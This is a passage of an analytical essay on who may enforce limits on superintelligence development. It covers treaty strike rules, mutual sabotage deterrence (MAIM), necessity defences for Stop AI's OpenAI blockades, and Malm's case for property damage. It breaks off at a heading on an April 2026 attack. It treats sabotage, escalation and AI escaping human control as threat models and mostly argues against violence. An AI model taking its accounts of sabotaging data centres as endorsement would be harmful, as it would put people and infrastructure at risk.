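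States that had opposed the action would also have to answer for their claims. This would correct an imbalance, since a government that blocks a justified strike normally faces no penalty for its mistake. If the Council refused permission, the state proposing the strike could take its case to a coalition of democracies, which would follow similar procedures. The coalition's approval would not make the strike legal under the present Charter, so this part of the plan would require a change in the law.

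Buchanan and Keohane also anticipated that a powerful state might agree to pay compensation and then refuse. They suggested that the state deposit assets beforehand, as the United States and Iran arranged when they settled the hostage crisis in 1981. To stop the state from vetoing the review, the Council could decide in advance to treat votes on it as procedural, since no member can veto procedural votes.

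A simple model shows how a deposit might work. Suppose A thinks destroying a real project is worth V, and will lose a deposit of D if the project turns out not to exist. If A ignores every other cost, it gains from striking only when its confidence p is high enough:

p > D ÷ (V + D)

A deposit large enough to restrain a government with ordinary fears would have almost no effect on one that feared extinction. If A values stopping the project at $10 billion, a deposit of $40 billion would deter it unless it was more than 80% sure. But if A believes the project could kill everyone and values stopping it at $100 trillion, the same deposit would deter it only if it was less than about 0.04% sure.

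Inspectors reviewing the strike might establish that the bombed data centre had held more chips than the treaty allowed, but they could rarely tell whether the next training run would have killed anyone. If A held back and the disaster happened, nobody would be left to penalise the states that had blocked the strike. A reviewer could more fairly judge A on whether B had broken a published limit and whether A had described its evidence honestly. This would work best if the limit already bound B.

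Article XII of the AI draft requires much less. The attacker must publish a statement, but no impartial body would test the evidence beforehand, and the council that reviews the action might include the attacker. Buchanan and Keohane's fallback, a coalition of democracies, would not suit the AI draft because it would exclude China.

*Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005) disputes, on moral grounds, Buchanan and Keohane's argument that preventive force may sometimes be justified. In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, they later examined the legitimacy of the Security Council and ways of supplementing it. The third-state rule would be less of an obstacle if a state agreed in advance to accept intervention on its own territory, but a government determined to build superintelligence has little reason to agree.

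### Whether two great powers are an authority

Agreement between the United States and China would count for more than agreement between close allies. The two rivals distrust each other and gather their own intelligence, so they are less likely to make the same mistake. They would also have to halt their own largest training runs, whereas the five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons when they asked others to give up theirs.

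But the draft lets a single member launch a military strike without the two powers agreeing, even though the council must approve a challenge inspection by consensus. If each of the two powers had an independent 5% chance of wrongly favouring a strike, the chance that both would do so is 0.25%, compared with a 40% chance of a wrongful strike when any of ten such states can act alone. Requiring consensus for force would keep much of the protection that comes from making rivals agree.

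Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can stop a state from acting as it thinks it must to protect itself. They hope their short deadlines would persuade governments to wait for the council's ruling. A consensus rule would also let either power shield an ally, and a delay could be fatal if the danger were real. These are good reasons for a fast procedure, perhaps with an emergency vote within hours, but weaker reasons for approving strikes by a single state in advance, since a desperate government could still strike without approval and answer for it later.

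Members of the agreement would have accepted the council's role when they joined, however little say it gave them. B never joined, so even if both powers approved a strike, B would face two states that wrote a rule, decided that B had broken it and sent aircraft to enforce it. To B, the council would be a coalition with more power and perhaps better evidence than A has alone, but B would not have consented to its use of force any more than to A's.

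The two powers also have an interest in the result. They lead the field, and under the draft their inspectors would approve everyone else's medium-sized training runs. Their willingness to restrict themselves is good evidence that they take the danger seriously, but their willingness to restrict a newcomer is weaker evidence because they might want to do that anyway.

The council would have a stronger claim to judge B if an independent body established the facts and smaller countries had votes. On Nozick's account of protection firms, the strong should also compensate those they prevent from taking risks. B's compensation could be, for instance, supervised access to safe AI, but the draft offers that access only to members and would deny B the chips.

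## Is threatening to sabotage a rival's project a form of enforcement?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the leading AI powers were already holding each other back without a treaty. They called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under it, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

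### Why a rival would sabotage the leader

Suppose A and B are great powers with large AI projects, and B is ahead. If only B gets superintelligence, B might develop weapons faster than anyone could respond, including some that could disable A's nuclear forces. B might promise not to use them, but A could not hold B to that promise once B was so much stronger. If B lost control of the superintelligence, everyone would be in danger, including A. So A has a strong reason to stop B whether it expects B to succeed or fail.

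If A threatens to sabotage B's AI project, it can probably carry out the threat, because the most advanced AI depends on a small number of very large data centres. A could use covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks or, as a last resort, physical attacks. B knows this, and if it expects to lose its investment, it has a reason to slow down or negotiate. Since B can threaten A in the same way, neither should gain by racing.

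Critics doubted that a lead in AI would matter so much. In April 2025 Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, pointed out that China was only about six months behind the United States, could probably steal American models, and could protect its nuclear weapons against a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that a lead of months could become overwhelming through an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research in which systems design their own successors with hardly any human oversight.

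In December 2025 Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, put numbers on the argument, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he thought it 60% likely that China would carry out enough sabotage to delay American AI by six months or more. If that happened too, he gave a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war:

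0.70 × 0.60 × 0.60 ≈ 0.25

Raising all three guesses by ten percentage points gives 39%, and lowering them by ten gives 15%. On Delaney's figures, MAIM is a serious possibility but not the most likely outcome.

Hendrycks and colleagues say in an appendix that they are describing a dynamic and do not advocate attacks. Wildeford and Delaney found it hard to tell whether the paper was a forecast or a recommendation, and a commenter who defended it admitted it could have been clearer. The commenter thought states should work to keep one another's AI projects vulnerable to sabotage. A person can want this without wanting any sabotage, much as Walzer accepted nuclear threats in the hope that nobody would carry them out. But a threat deters only if the other side believes it, so anyone who recommends keeping the threat credible has to accept some risk that a government will act on it.

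### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could devastate the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple model of why this discourages a first strike. Let π be the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of making the attempt. The strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

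V* = (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

If D is 1,000 and I is 10, a strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile when the prize is worth more than about 122. At a 10% chance, the prize must be worth more than 9,100. A government that hides its weapons well lowers the chance of success, which gives its enemy a good reason not to strike.

The paper argues that a race to AGI has no such restraint. The loser could not launch a second strike, because either the winner would dominate it in every field or the winner's AI would escape control and ruin both states. A state that wants to stop its rival therefore has to act before the rival finishes.

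| | Nuclear deterrence | Threatened AI sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A nuclear attack, which is usually unmistakable | A project that a rival judges too dangerous |
| Timing of the response | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| Effect of the response | Devastates the attacker | Delays or ends the project, if it works |
| Cost of waiting to be sure | Small, if enough weapons would survive | Possibly everything |

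Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two differ. They call MAIM "preemption" and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Most such sabotage would be prevention, because a project that is months from completion is not an imminent harm, and the 2025 paper uses the word "preventive". The difference in the last row of the table is the most worrying. An officer who sees a doubtful missile warning can safely wait if the submarines at sea would survive an attack, but a government that suspects a secret AI project may think it cannot safely wait.

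### A rule, a warning and a chance to comply

Sanctioned enforcement needs a published rule, a warning, a chance to comply and an authorised judge. MAIM can supply everything except the judge.

A could announce that it will disrupt any project in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human involvement, Hendrycks's example of a line that states should not cross. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend an "escalation ladder", a known sequence of responses from mild to severe, so that B could take a small disruption as a warning of worse to come. B could comply by keeping people in charge of the research and letting inspectors confirm it. To keep the standoff stable, the paper also advises states to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would endanger fewer people, and to learn to tell a dangerous project from one that merely runs consumer services.

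Covert sabotage doesn't fit this model well. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can work even if nobody knows who carried out an attack, because B will be wary of racing if it expects someone to attack. That may be true of deterrence. But if B can't tell whether A, another rival or a fault in its own software made its systems fail, it doesn't know which rule it has broken or whom to ask. A would have to admit to the sabotage, at least privately to B, before the sabotage could count as a warning.

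Even if A acts openly, it is still judging its own case. MAIM is fairer than an ordinary ultimatum because B can threaten A in the same way. But B has as much reason as A to trust its own verdict, and there is no higher authority to settle a disagreement about what is happening inside a data centre.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, called such threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression", because the state that seeks total dominance is the coercive one. They add that a bid for superintelligence could count as an act of war, and that international norms will change once governments understand the danger. They address whether sabotage could be justified, but not who may decide. The law of self-defence does not yet help them either, since A would be acting before any attack was imminent, or against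 a B that was merely careless.

### Whether A would notice in time

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that governments could easily misread one another's progress. If China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, American officials might think it was preparing for superintelligence and order an attack. They might also miss a real breakthrough, because better algorithms do not show up in satellite pictures. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials from two administrations said it had surprised them.

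Arnold thinks these errors could reinforce each other until each side wanted to strike first, because, as Hobbes saw, fear of an attack is a reason to attack. Spying could make matters worse, since a spy who can see how far B has got can also steal what B has learned. B therefore has good reason to treat A's monitoring as an attempt to win the race.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a problem with any race to superintelligence, and that a government with no inspection rights and no agreed escalation ladder would be more likely to panic. They also expect a recursion to take months or years, leaving time to respond. They are probably right that the fear would exist without the theory, but they also want governments to become more accepting of sabotage, which could make a mistaken attack more likely even if the fear stayed the same.

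### Where the line falls

David Abecassis, writing for himself in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), lists seven conditions for A to deter B. B must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing a line that A can monitor and has clearly communicated. B must believe that A is able and willing to carry out its threat. The threatened harm must outweigh what B would gain, and B must care about such losses and gains.

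He thinks the proposed line fails early on this list. AI companies automate their research a little at a time, so B could go from 30% automation to 35% and then 40% without any step that obviously justified an attack. Progress is also general, so an AI system that writes better software will usually be better at AI research too, and its makers may not know how capable it is until they have trained it. B could therefore cross the line by accident, or appear to have crossed it while still well short.

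Abecassis also finds the plan circular. A is supposed to threaten sabotage to make B accept inspections, but A can't tell when to carry out the threat until it has inspectors in B's data centres. He suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Outsiders could see these more easily, though the world would have to wait longer for some of AI's benefits.

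Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have said they might respond to a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no one seems willing to test how devastating it would have to be. They also note that laws often use vague words such as "reasonable". But courts hear both sides before deciding what "reasonable" means in a particular case, and MAIM has no equivalent process. If A alone decides what counts as an intelligence recursion, a vague rule gives A more freedom to act and makes it harder for B to know how to comply.

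They also argue that a state which hardens its project and refuses to be transparent would confirm its hostile intentions. That inference is risky. Iran has hidden its surviving uranium from inspectors, and says it did so partly because of the danger of further attacks. Inspectors who show A that B's project is harmless may also show A how to disable it, so B might refuse them even if it has no plan to dominate anyone.

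### Whether sabotage would work, and what might follow

A's threat of sabotage may not deter B if the sabotage would only delay B's project. Abecassis reports that in war games about AI, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, but he had never seen this stop development. B might tolerate a delay if it thinks it is competing for permanent security. If success is worth 100 times what the project costs, B should still try as long as its chance of getting past the saboteurs is above 1%.

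The RAND researchers make the related point that a state loses its project whether it stops or is attacked, so B might as well continue and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that B would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and that A could aim its threats at the riskiest methods to push B towards safer ones. This claim is more modest than the original, since it allows that B may keep racing, and it is easier to believe.

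A could threaten something worse than the loss of the project, but B can make threats too. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore rather risk American domination, which is uncertain, than risk nuclear war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that AI projects may become resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage. The arrangement would then depend on the threat of missile strikes, which the paper calls "dangerously unstable".

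Escalation ladders might reduce this danger, because B would have several chances to back down before anyone fired a missile. They could also draw A into war step by step, if each failed act of sabotage made it harder for A to stop without looking weak.

Two of those RAND researchers, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, would rather make sabotage less tempting. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and assurances in place of threats of preventive war. Resilience is nearly the opposite of the vulnerability that MAIM requires. It makes sense if the main danger is war between the great powers, but if the main danger is an AI escaping control, a data centre that nobody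 can disable adds to the danger.

### Striking to keep an advantage

A threat to sabotage a rival's project does not oblige the state making it to stop its own. State A could disable State B's data centres, arguing that superintelligence is too dangerous to build, and then build it itself. Delaney thinks that if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead, the United States would probably escalate. He also thinks a China worried enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own work in return for an American slowdown. This is plausible if China fears a loss of control over AI, but if it mainly fears coming second, it might prefer to slow the Americans down and continue its own work.

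Hendrycks and Khoja say that a country with little AI of its own, such as Russia, might choose outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Such a country would give up very little by demanding that everyone stop developing AI.

A's claim to be protecting everyone would be easier to believe if it opened its own data centres to inspection before it threatened B's.

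### From standoff to agreement

Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asked in May 2025 what would keep such a standoff stable. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, name three main conditions: how well states can see one another's projects, how well they can sabotage them, and how long a "breakout" would take. A breakout is a secret advance beyond the level that rivals will tolerate. The conditions combine into a simple test:

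time to notice + time to respond < breakout time

If A needs four months to notice B's project and two to disrupt it, a breakout time of a year leaves it six months to spare. If better algorithms cut the breakout time to five months, A will be too late even if its spies and saboteurs are as good as before. A might then decide to act on the first rumour.

States could lengthen the margin by agreeing to more monitoring, as in the Treaty on Open Skies, under which countries let one another fly reconnaissance aircraft over their territory. They could also dismantle chips and data centres, as naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922. Neither measure would be enough if existing AI systems could already automate AI research, because even a small stock of chips might allow a fast breakout. States might have to delete those systems, and proving that no copy remained would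 be difficult.

Barnett and Scher add a fourth factor, the escalation ladder, which should have no sudden jumps in severity and should include clear ways to back down. They also point out that a laboratory must protect its work well enough to keep it from terrorists, but loosely enough that rival governments can watch and disrupt it. Each attack may also teach the victim how to prevent the next one, so sabotage could stop working over time. They rate the risk of war in such a standoff as high. Even a stable balance between the two powers would not prevent an accident, since both might build dangerous systems for economic reasons without seeking to dominate each other.

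They would therefore like the standoff to lead to an "Off Switch", the technical and legal machinery for a coordinated halt, though they list how this might happen as an open question. An alarming accident might persuade governments to cooperate, but they ask whether an AI that escaped control would have the same effect as one that upset the balance of power. Monitoring that states set up to make their threats credible could later serve a treaty, and sharing the benefits of AI might make a halt easier to accept. They think an early agreement against secret projects may be essential, because without one neither side could trust that the other had stopped.

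Hendrycks and Khoja are more confident about this transition. They call deterrence an "organic pathway" to cooperation, since wary rivals won't accept a halt unless somebody can detect and stop cheating. Delaney agrees that both sides in a stable standoff would want better verification, but warns that until they have it, each will feel pressure to break out first. So the standoff gives B reason to seek inspections of A's project while resisting inspections of its own. The two states could exchange access in stages, perhaps starting with the location of their chips, so neither had to expose everything at once.

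Inspections would give A and B a shared set of facts, but each could still decide for itself that those facts justified sabotage. To turn the threat into authorised enforcement, they would also have to let someone else make that decision, and refrain from acting when it went against them. MIRI's later draft treaty, which Scher helped to write, does not fully meet these conditions, because any member could still strike before the council ruled.

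## May a private person break the law to prevent a catastrophe?

States A and B have no court above them, but a resident of B usually does. Suppose she lives near the facility, believes the machine will kill everyone, and has given up on her government. She could sit down at the gates and wait for the police, break in and wreck equipment, or attack the people who work there. These crimes differ in how far their effects can be undone, though people often praise or condemn them together as "direct action" because the motive can be the same. Police can carry her away from a sit-in and an owner can replace a machine, but nobody can reverse a death. Even someone who means only to damage a building may hurt a guard she didn't know was there.

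### The necessity defence

A court would probably acquit a lost hiker who broke into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard. She could raise the necessity defence, which the Model Penal Code calls a choice of evils. The Code is a 1962 template that many American states have partly copied. Under section 3.02, she must have believed that breaking in was necessary to avoid harm to herself or someone else, and that harm must be greater than the one the law against breaking in is meant to prevent. The defence is not available if another rule already covers the situation or if the legislature plainly meant to exclude it.

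Under the Code, if she honestly believed she was freezing, a court starts from that belief, even if a ranger's hut was just behind the trees. But the court decides which evil is greater, so she can't defend herself by saying that she values a forest above a human life. If she was reckless in deciding that she had to act, she loses the defence to any crime that requires only recklessness.

Courts that follow the older common law usually require four things:

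- a greater harm: freezing to death is worse than a broken window
- imminence: the storm is here tonight, not in next month's forecast
- no legal alternative: she has no phone signal and no other shelter
- a causal link: the cabin will actually keep her warm

In California, a defendant who pleads necessity must also show that a reasonable person would have shared her belief. A judge who thinks the evidence could not establish every element of the defence can keep it from the jury, and judges often do so in protest cases.

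Section 3.02 doesn't mention imminence, so it is more favourable to someone who fears a slow disaster. But the word "necessary" excludes many of the cases that an imminence requirement would, because breaking the law is rarely necessary while there is still time to try something lawful.

### Defence of others

B's resident might instead claim that she was defending other people. Under the Model Penal Code, she may use the force that they could justifiably use to defend themselves, if she believes they need her help. The force must be immediately necessary to protect them against someone's unlawful force "on the present occasion". She may kill only to prevent death, serious injury, kidnapping or rape.

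David Krueger, an AI researcher who runs a safety charity, invoked something like this defence in 2026 when he said that AI companies "have put a gun to all of our heads". He was urging people to take non-violent action, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ last year*. A real gunman would meet the conditions, because he threatens unlawful force now and disarming him ends the threat. A programmer who trains a dangerous system uses no force, may be breaking no law, and shares the work with many others, so stopping him may not end the threat. Krueger's complaint that nobody agreed to the risk is a good one, but it doesn't satisfy the conditions of the defence.

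This argument came up in a much more violent case in 1994, when a man who had killed an abortion doctor and the doctor's escort in Florida wanted to claim that he was defending the unborn. The trial judge refused to let him, and the state's supreme court upheld the conviction. The killer was sure that he was preventing many deaths. If that were enough to justify killing, courts would have to accept the same defence from anyone who sincerely regarded a lawful activity as mass killing.

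### How courts have treated protesters

In 1989 about thirty people entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, to protest against American aid to El Salvador. They chanted, splashed fake blood on the walls and refused to leave. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court held that necessity can never excuse "indirect" civil disobedience, which means breaking a law that is not the object of the protest. The judges reasoned that a lawfully adopted policy does not count as a harm that could justify breaking the law. They also said that a sit-in could not stop the aid unless Congress acted, and that protesters could always lobby Congress instead.

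The last point is harsh on people whose lobbying has failed for years, but the point about causation is strong. The cabin protects the hiker whether or not anyone agrees with her, while the Tucson protesters needed to change other people's minds, which they could also have tried to do by protesting outside.

In October 2007 Greenpeace activists climbed the chimney of the Kingsnorth coal power station in Kent and painted the prime minister's first name on it. Cleaning the chimney cost about £30,000, and prosecutors charged six of the activists with criminal damage. The six relied on a defence in English law, the "lawful excuse" in the Criminal Damage Act 1971, which allows a person to damage property in order to protect other property that she believes is in immediate need of protection. Her belief must be honest but need not be justified. The climate scientist James Hansen testified about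 the damage that carbon emissions cause, and in September 2008 the jury acquitted all six by a majority.

Kingsnorth emitted around 20,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a day, roughly one part in 4,000 of the world's total. Closing it for a day would have reduced climate damage very slightly, because each tonne adds to the damage. The acquittal is still weak authority for anyone else, because juries give no reasons and their verdicts do not bind later courts.

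In the United States, by contrast, the courts rejected Tim DeChristopher's claim of necessity. In December 2008 he joined a government auction of oil and gas leases in Utah and won about $1.8 million worth of them, with no means of paying, to keep drillers off the land. The trial judge barred him from arguing necessity, a jury convicted him, and he received a two-year prison sentence. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2012 because he had lawful alternatives. Environmental groups had sued before the auction, and in January 2009 a judge blocked dozens of the leases. DeChristopher could not have known that the groups would win, but a reasonable lawful alternative rules out the necessity defence even if its success is uncertain.

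English judges have since narrowed the defences available to climate protesters. In 2024 the Court of Appeal largely closed off the argument that an owner would have consented to the damage if he had understood the climate crisis. Just Stop Oil (2026) reports that a judge in Oxford ruled out that argument and a proportionality defence for two of its supporters, students who sprayed paint on a university building in 2023. The students received suspended sentences. Some juries still acquit. In November 2026 one cleared five activists of conspiring to smash a newspaper company's windows, according to their own movement, Extinction Rebellion UK, in *Jury declares protestors not guilty of conspiracy in “Victory for common sense”* (2026).

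California allows a narrower defence based on a good-faith mistake about the law. Duane Morris' *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, a law firm's blog post, describes an activist who asked a law professor and a former prosecutor whether his plan was lawful and was told it was. The court rejected his necessity defence but held that he should have been allowed to argue that he mistakenly believed in good faith that he had one. Such a mistake can defeat charges that require a specific intent, including trespass with intent to interfere with a business. It excuses the defendant's misunderstanding of the law but does not permit anyone to repeat the act.

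### Stop AI's blockades of OpenAI

Stop AI is a small activist group in the San Francisco Bay Area that wants a permanent worldwide ban on developing AI. Its members blocked OpenAI's entrance in September and October 2024, according to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, a critical opinion piece. The group announced before the October blockade that its members would plead necessity. One organiser hoped an acquittal would leave them free to keep blocking AI offices, but it would have settled only that case.

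On 22 February 2025, members chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could continue protesting on the public pavement a few feet away, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS AFTER CHAINING DOORS* (2026). They refused, and officers cut the chain. KQED, a public broadcaster, reported that the defendants readily admitted the blockade and wanted a trial to draw attention to their cause.

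Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher in her late sixties, was the first member to stand trial in San Francisco. Her lawyer planned to argue necessity and had subpoenaed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to testify about the danger, but a judge quashed the subpoena. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for her. The District Attorney announced on 9 June 2026 that the jury had convicted her of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse.

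Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports her lawyer's statement that the judge then dismissed, on free-speech grounds, the charge of interfering with a business. Kaufmyn received fourteen days in jail, which credits would halve, and an order to stay at least twenty yards from OpenAI's headquarters. The plan to argue necessity failed to protect her, but the verdict doesn't establish why. Neither the prosecutors' announcement nor Gazetteer SF's report mentions whether the judge let the jury consider necessity, though Russell's testimony suggests the jury heard at least something about the danger.

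The blockade would have had trouble meeting three of the four elements. It easily passes the comparison of harms if the danger is real, because a locked door is a trivial harm next to human extinction. But Kaufmyn told KQED that she feared extinction within one to three years. That is alarmingly soon for humanity to end, but far too distant for a court to treat as imminent. Another defendant, Guido Reichstadter, called the threat imminent but also said that nobody knew how close the edge was. That uncertainty means the catastrophe could be close, but a court needs some evidence that it is.

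Stop AI also had lawful alternatives. ControlAI, an advocacy group, briefs members of Congress and calls for a law against creating superintelligence, as its American director explained in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*. In November 2026 four organisations asked a San Francisco court for an injunction against OpenAI and other leading developers (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Kaufmyn could say that nothing of this kind had worked by the time she acted. But after her sentencing she told Gazetteer SF that the group was turning to City Hall because it was officials who needed to stop the companies.

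The causal link was the weakest part. Stop AI might have answered *Schoon* by pointing out that a tax clerk can't end a war, whereas OpenAI's staff build the thing it fears. But the February blockade took place on a Saturday, when the offices were closed. Suppose it had stopped a full day's work. If OpenAI were two years from superintelligence, or about 500 working days, the blockade would have delayed it by 0.2 per cent and its competitors not at all. Shutting Kingsnorth for a day would at least have reduced carbon emissions slightly, but a day's delay to a machine that will kill everyone would only postpone the deaths, unless people used the time to stop it.

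The group had planned to rely partly on harms that AI is already causing. Kaufmyn spoke from jail about surveillance, lost jobs and suicides. These harms are easier to call imminent than extinction is, but locking OpenAI's front door would not have prevented them either.

### Public disobedience and its limits

A blockade that fails as an emergency measure can still make sense as a protest. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls defined civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or policy. He thought it had to be public and non-violent because it appeals to the majority's sense of justice. Those who disobey accept the legal consequences, which shows that they are sincere and still respect the law in general.

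Kaufmyn fits this description quite well. She acted in daylight, hurt nobody, and said before the trial that she was willing to accept the consequences. Asking for an acquittal doesn't contradict that, since she could argue her case and still respect the verdict. It also matters less here that the office was closed, because an appeal to the public can succeed without interrupting anyone's work.

Rawls wanted civil disobedience reserved for substantial and clear injustices, above all denials of equal basic liberties, and only after ordinary political appeals had failed. He was wary of disobedience over economic policy, because people can reasonably disagree about complicated facts. The probability that AI will kill everyone is also a complicated fact. Stop AI could base its protest on consent instead, since it is much easier to show that companies are imposing a risk on people who never agreed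 to it than to show how large the risk is. Rawls also warned that if many groups with equally good grievances disobeyed at once, they could damage the institutions they were appealing to, so they might have to coordinate or take turns.

Candice Delmas thinks Rawls's model is too narrow. In *A Duty to Resist* (2018) she defends some "uncivil" disobedience, which may be secret, anonymous, offensive or violent, and which may include trying to escape punishment. People who hid fugitive slaves, for example, had to act in secret. Delmas argues that the familiar reasons for obeying the law, such as fairness and the duty to rescue people in danger, sometimes require breaking it. She still expects resisters to respect other people's basic interests, including their lives and bodily safety.

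Her argument is most convincing where the injustice is plain and the act itself helps the victim, as hiding a fugitive does. When the danger is disputed, it most strongly supports someone like an employee who secretly leaks proof that her company hid a failed safety test. The employee breaks the law and may hope never to be caught, but she gives courts and voters better evidence and, unlike someone who secretly wrecks the company's machines, leaves the decision to them.

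### Malm's case for damaging property

Andreas Malm defends that further step to protect the climate. *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021) argues that decades of peaceful campaigning have failed to stop new investment in fossil fuels, and that activists should start destroying the equipment that burns or carries them. Malm claims that movements now remembered as peaceful had militant wings that made the moderates seem reasonable to bargain with. He accepts that sabotage is a kind of violence but thinks it morally very different from violence against people, which he rejects. He also distinguishes the luxury emissions of the rich from those that poor people need to live.

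Critics dispute both Malm's historical examples and his forecast of what sabotage would achieve. The suffragettes and the African National Congress, two of those examples, fought for people who could not vote, while most activists in his intended audience can. Historians still disagree about whether the suffragettes' attacks on property hastened or delayed the vote. James Wilt, writing in Canadian Dimension in 2021, objected that Malm pays too little attention to the prison terms and repression that would follow sabotage. Others expect sabotage to turn voters against climate policy.

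A defender of the saboteur could reply that future generations and people in poor countries have no vote on a rich country's emissions or its development of AI. This is a real gap in democratic consent. But those people haven't authorised the saboteur either, and some of them may want the energy, or the medicines that AI might produce.

Malm's argument is also somewhat weaker when applied to AI than to climate. Scientists broadly agree that burning fossil fuels causes warming and can estimate how much each tonne adds, whereas AI researchers disagree widely about whether their work risks extinction. Damaging one AI company might also let a more careless one take the lead.

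### Why violence against people fails more of the tests

Attacks on people have all the weaknesses of a blockade and several more. The table applies the legal elements to a danger that is uncertain, probably years away, and spread across companies in several countries.

| | Blocking a door | Damaging equipment | Attacking people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater harm | Passes if the danger is real | Harder, since losses are larger and someone may be hurt | The injury is certain and the benefit a guess |
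| Imminence | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| No legal alternative | Fails | Fails | Fails, and less harmful crimes also remain |
| Causal link | Hours of delay at one company | Longer delay, but the owner can rebuild | Other people can continue the work |
| Defence of others | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fails, since the victim is not using unlawful force |

Anyone who defends a blockade with arithmetic instead of the table, on the grounds that even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction saves lives in expectation, needs a separate reason to rule out worse crimes. The same arithmetic would seem to justify a murder as easily as a few hours of trespass. Like A's strike, an attack might also raise the risk, for example by making companies more secretive or discrediting people who want them regulated. Fortune (2026) reported that Stop AI and Pause AI, a separate campaign group, both condemned the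 attack on Altman's home in April 2026.

The unilateralist's curse also gets worse here, because a danger to everyone gives every adult the same excuse to act. If one adult in ten million wrongly concluded that killing was necessary, a country with 200 million adults would have twenty killers who believed they were saving others. If they mistakenly blockaded offices instead, police could clear the blockades and a court could decide who was right.

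Necessity has rarely excused killing. In 1884 an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating a dying cabin boy, although they would probably have starved otherwise. The Model Penal Code's drafters were more willing to weigh lives saved against lives lost, and thought a person might be justified in breaching a dike and drowning a farm's occupants if nothing else could save a whole town. But in that example the flood is already coming, and the breach lowers the water regardless of what anyone else decides.

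An emergency of that kind could arise at B's facility. Suppose a technician there sees the machine behaving dangerously minutes before it is due to connect to the outside world. Her manager has ordered her not to touch it, and nobody with authority is answering the phone. If she shuts it down, she disobeys an order and perhaps breaks a law, but the danger is immediate, she has no lawful alternative, and cutting the power will stop the machine. She would have a good necessity defence even if the alarm proved false, provided she had reasonable grounds to believe it.

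## Does believing in an extinction risk commit a person to violence?

The technician who cuts the power has minutes to act and can see the machine misbehaving. Some critics of AI safety campaigners think that anyone who sincerely expects AI to kill everyone should feel that urgency every day and be willing to do far worse than disobey a manager.

### The consistency charge

Set out in steps, their argument runs:

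1. Human extinction is the worst thing that could happen.
2. Any means that lowers the probability of the worst outcome is justified.
3. Violence against the people who build advanced AI would lower that probability.
4. So anyone who sincerely believes that AI threatens extinction will be violent, or will at least approve of violence.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky answers the charge that believing in an extinction risk commits a person to violence. He attributes it mainly to opponents of AI regulation, including some accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. Some critics conclude that the believers are dangerous. Others notice that hardly any believers are violent and conclude that they don't mean what they say. A critic can't easily hold both views of the same people, because the argument gives no reason to fear people who don't really hold the belief. Yudkowsky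 also mocks a third conclusion, that the belief must be false because somebody could use it to justify violence. Whether a machine can kill everyone doesn't depend on how people who believe it can would behave.

The fourth step does not follow from the other three, because people often fail to do what they think is justified. Someone can believe she ought to give half her income to famine relief and still keep it. Peaceful behaviour would therefore be weak evidence of insincerity even if all the premises were true.

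The charge would also apply to many people whose sincerity nobody doubts. Most people who regard abortion as killing never attack a clinic. Yudkowsky points out that many people in 1945 expected every country to acquire nuclear weapons and eventually use them. They worked for years on agreements to stop the weapons from spreading, and did not attack the owners of uranium mines. The charge would mean that the heads of several leading AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, were either lying or in favour of violence against themselves when they signed a statement in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

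### The attack of 10 April 2026

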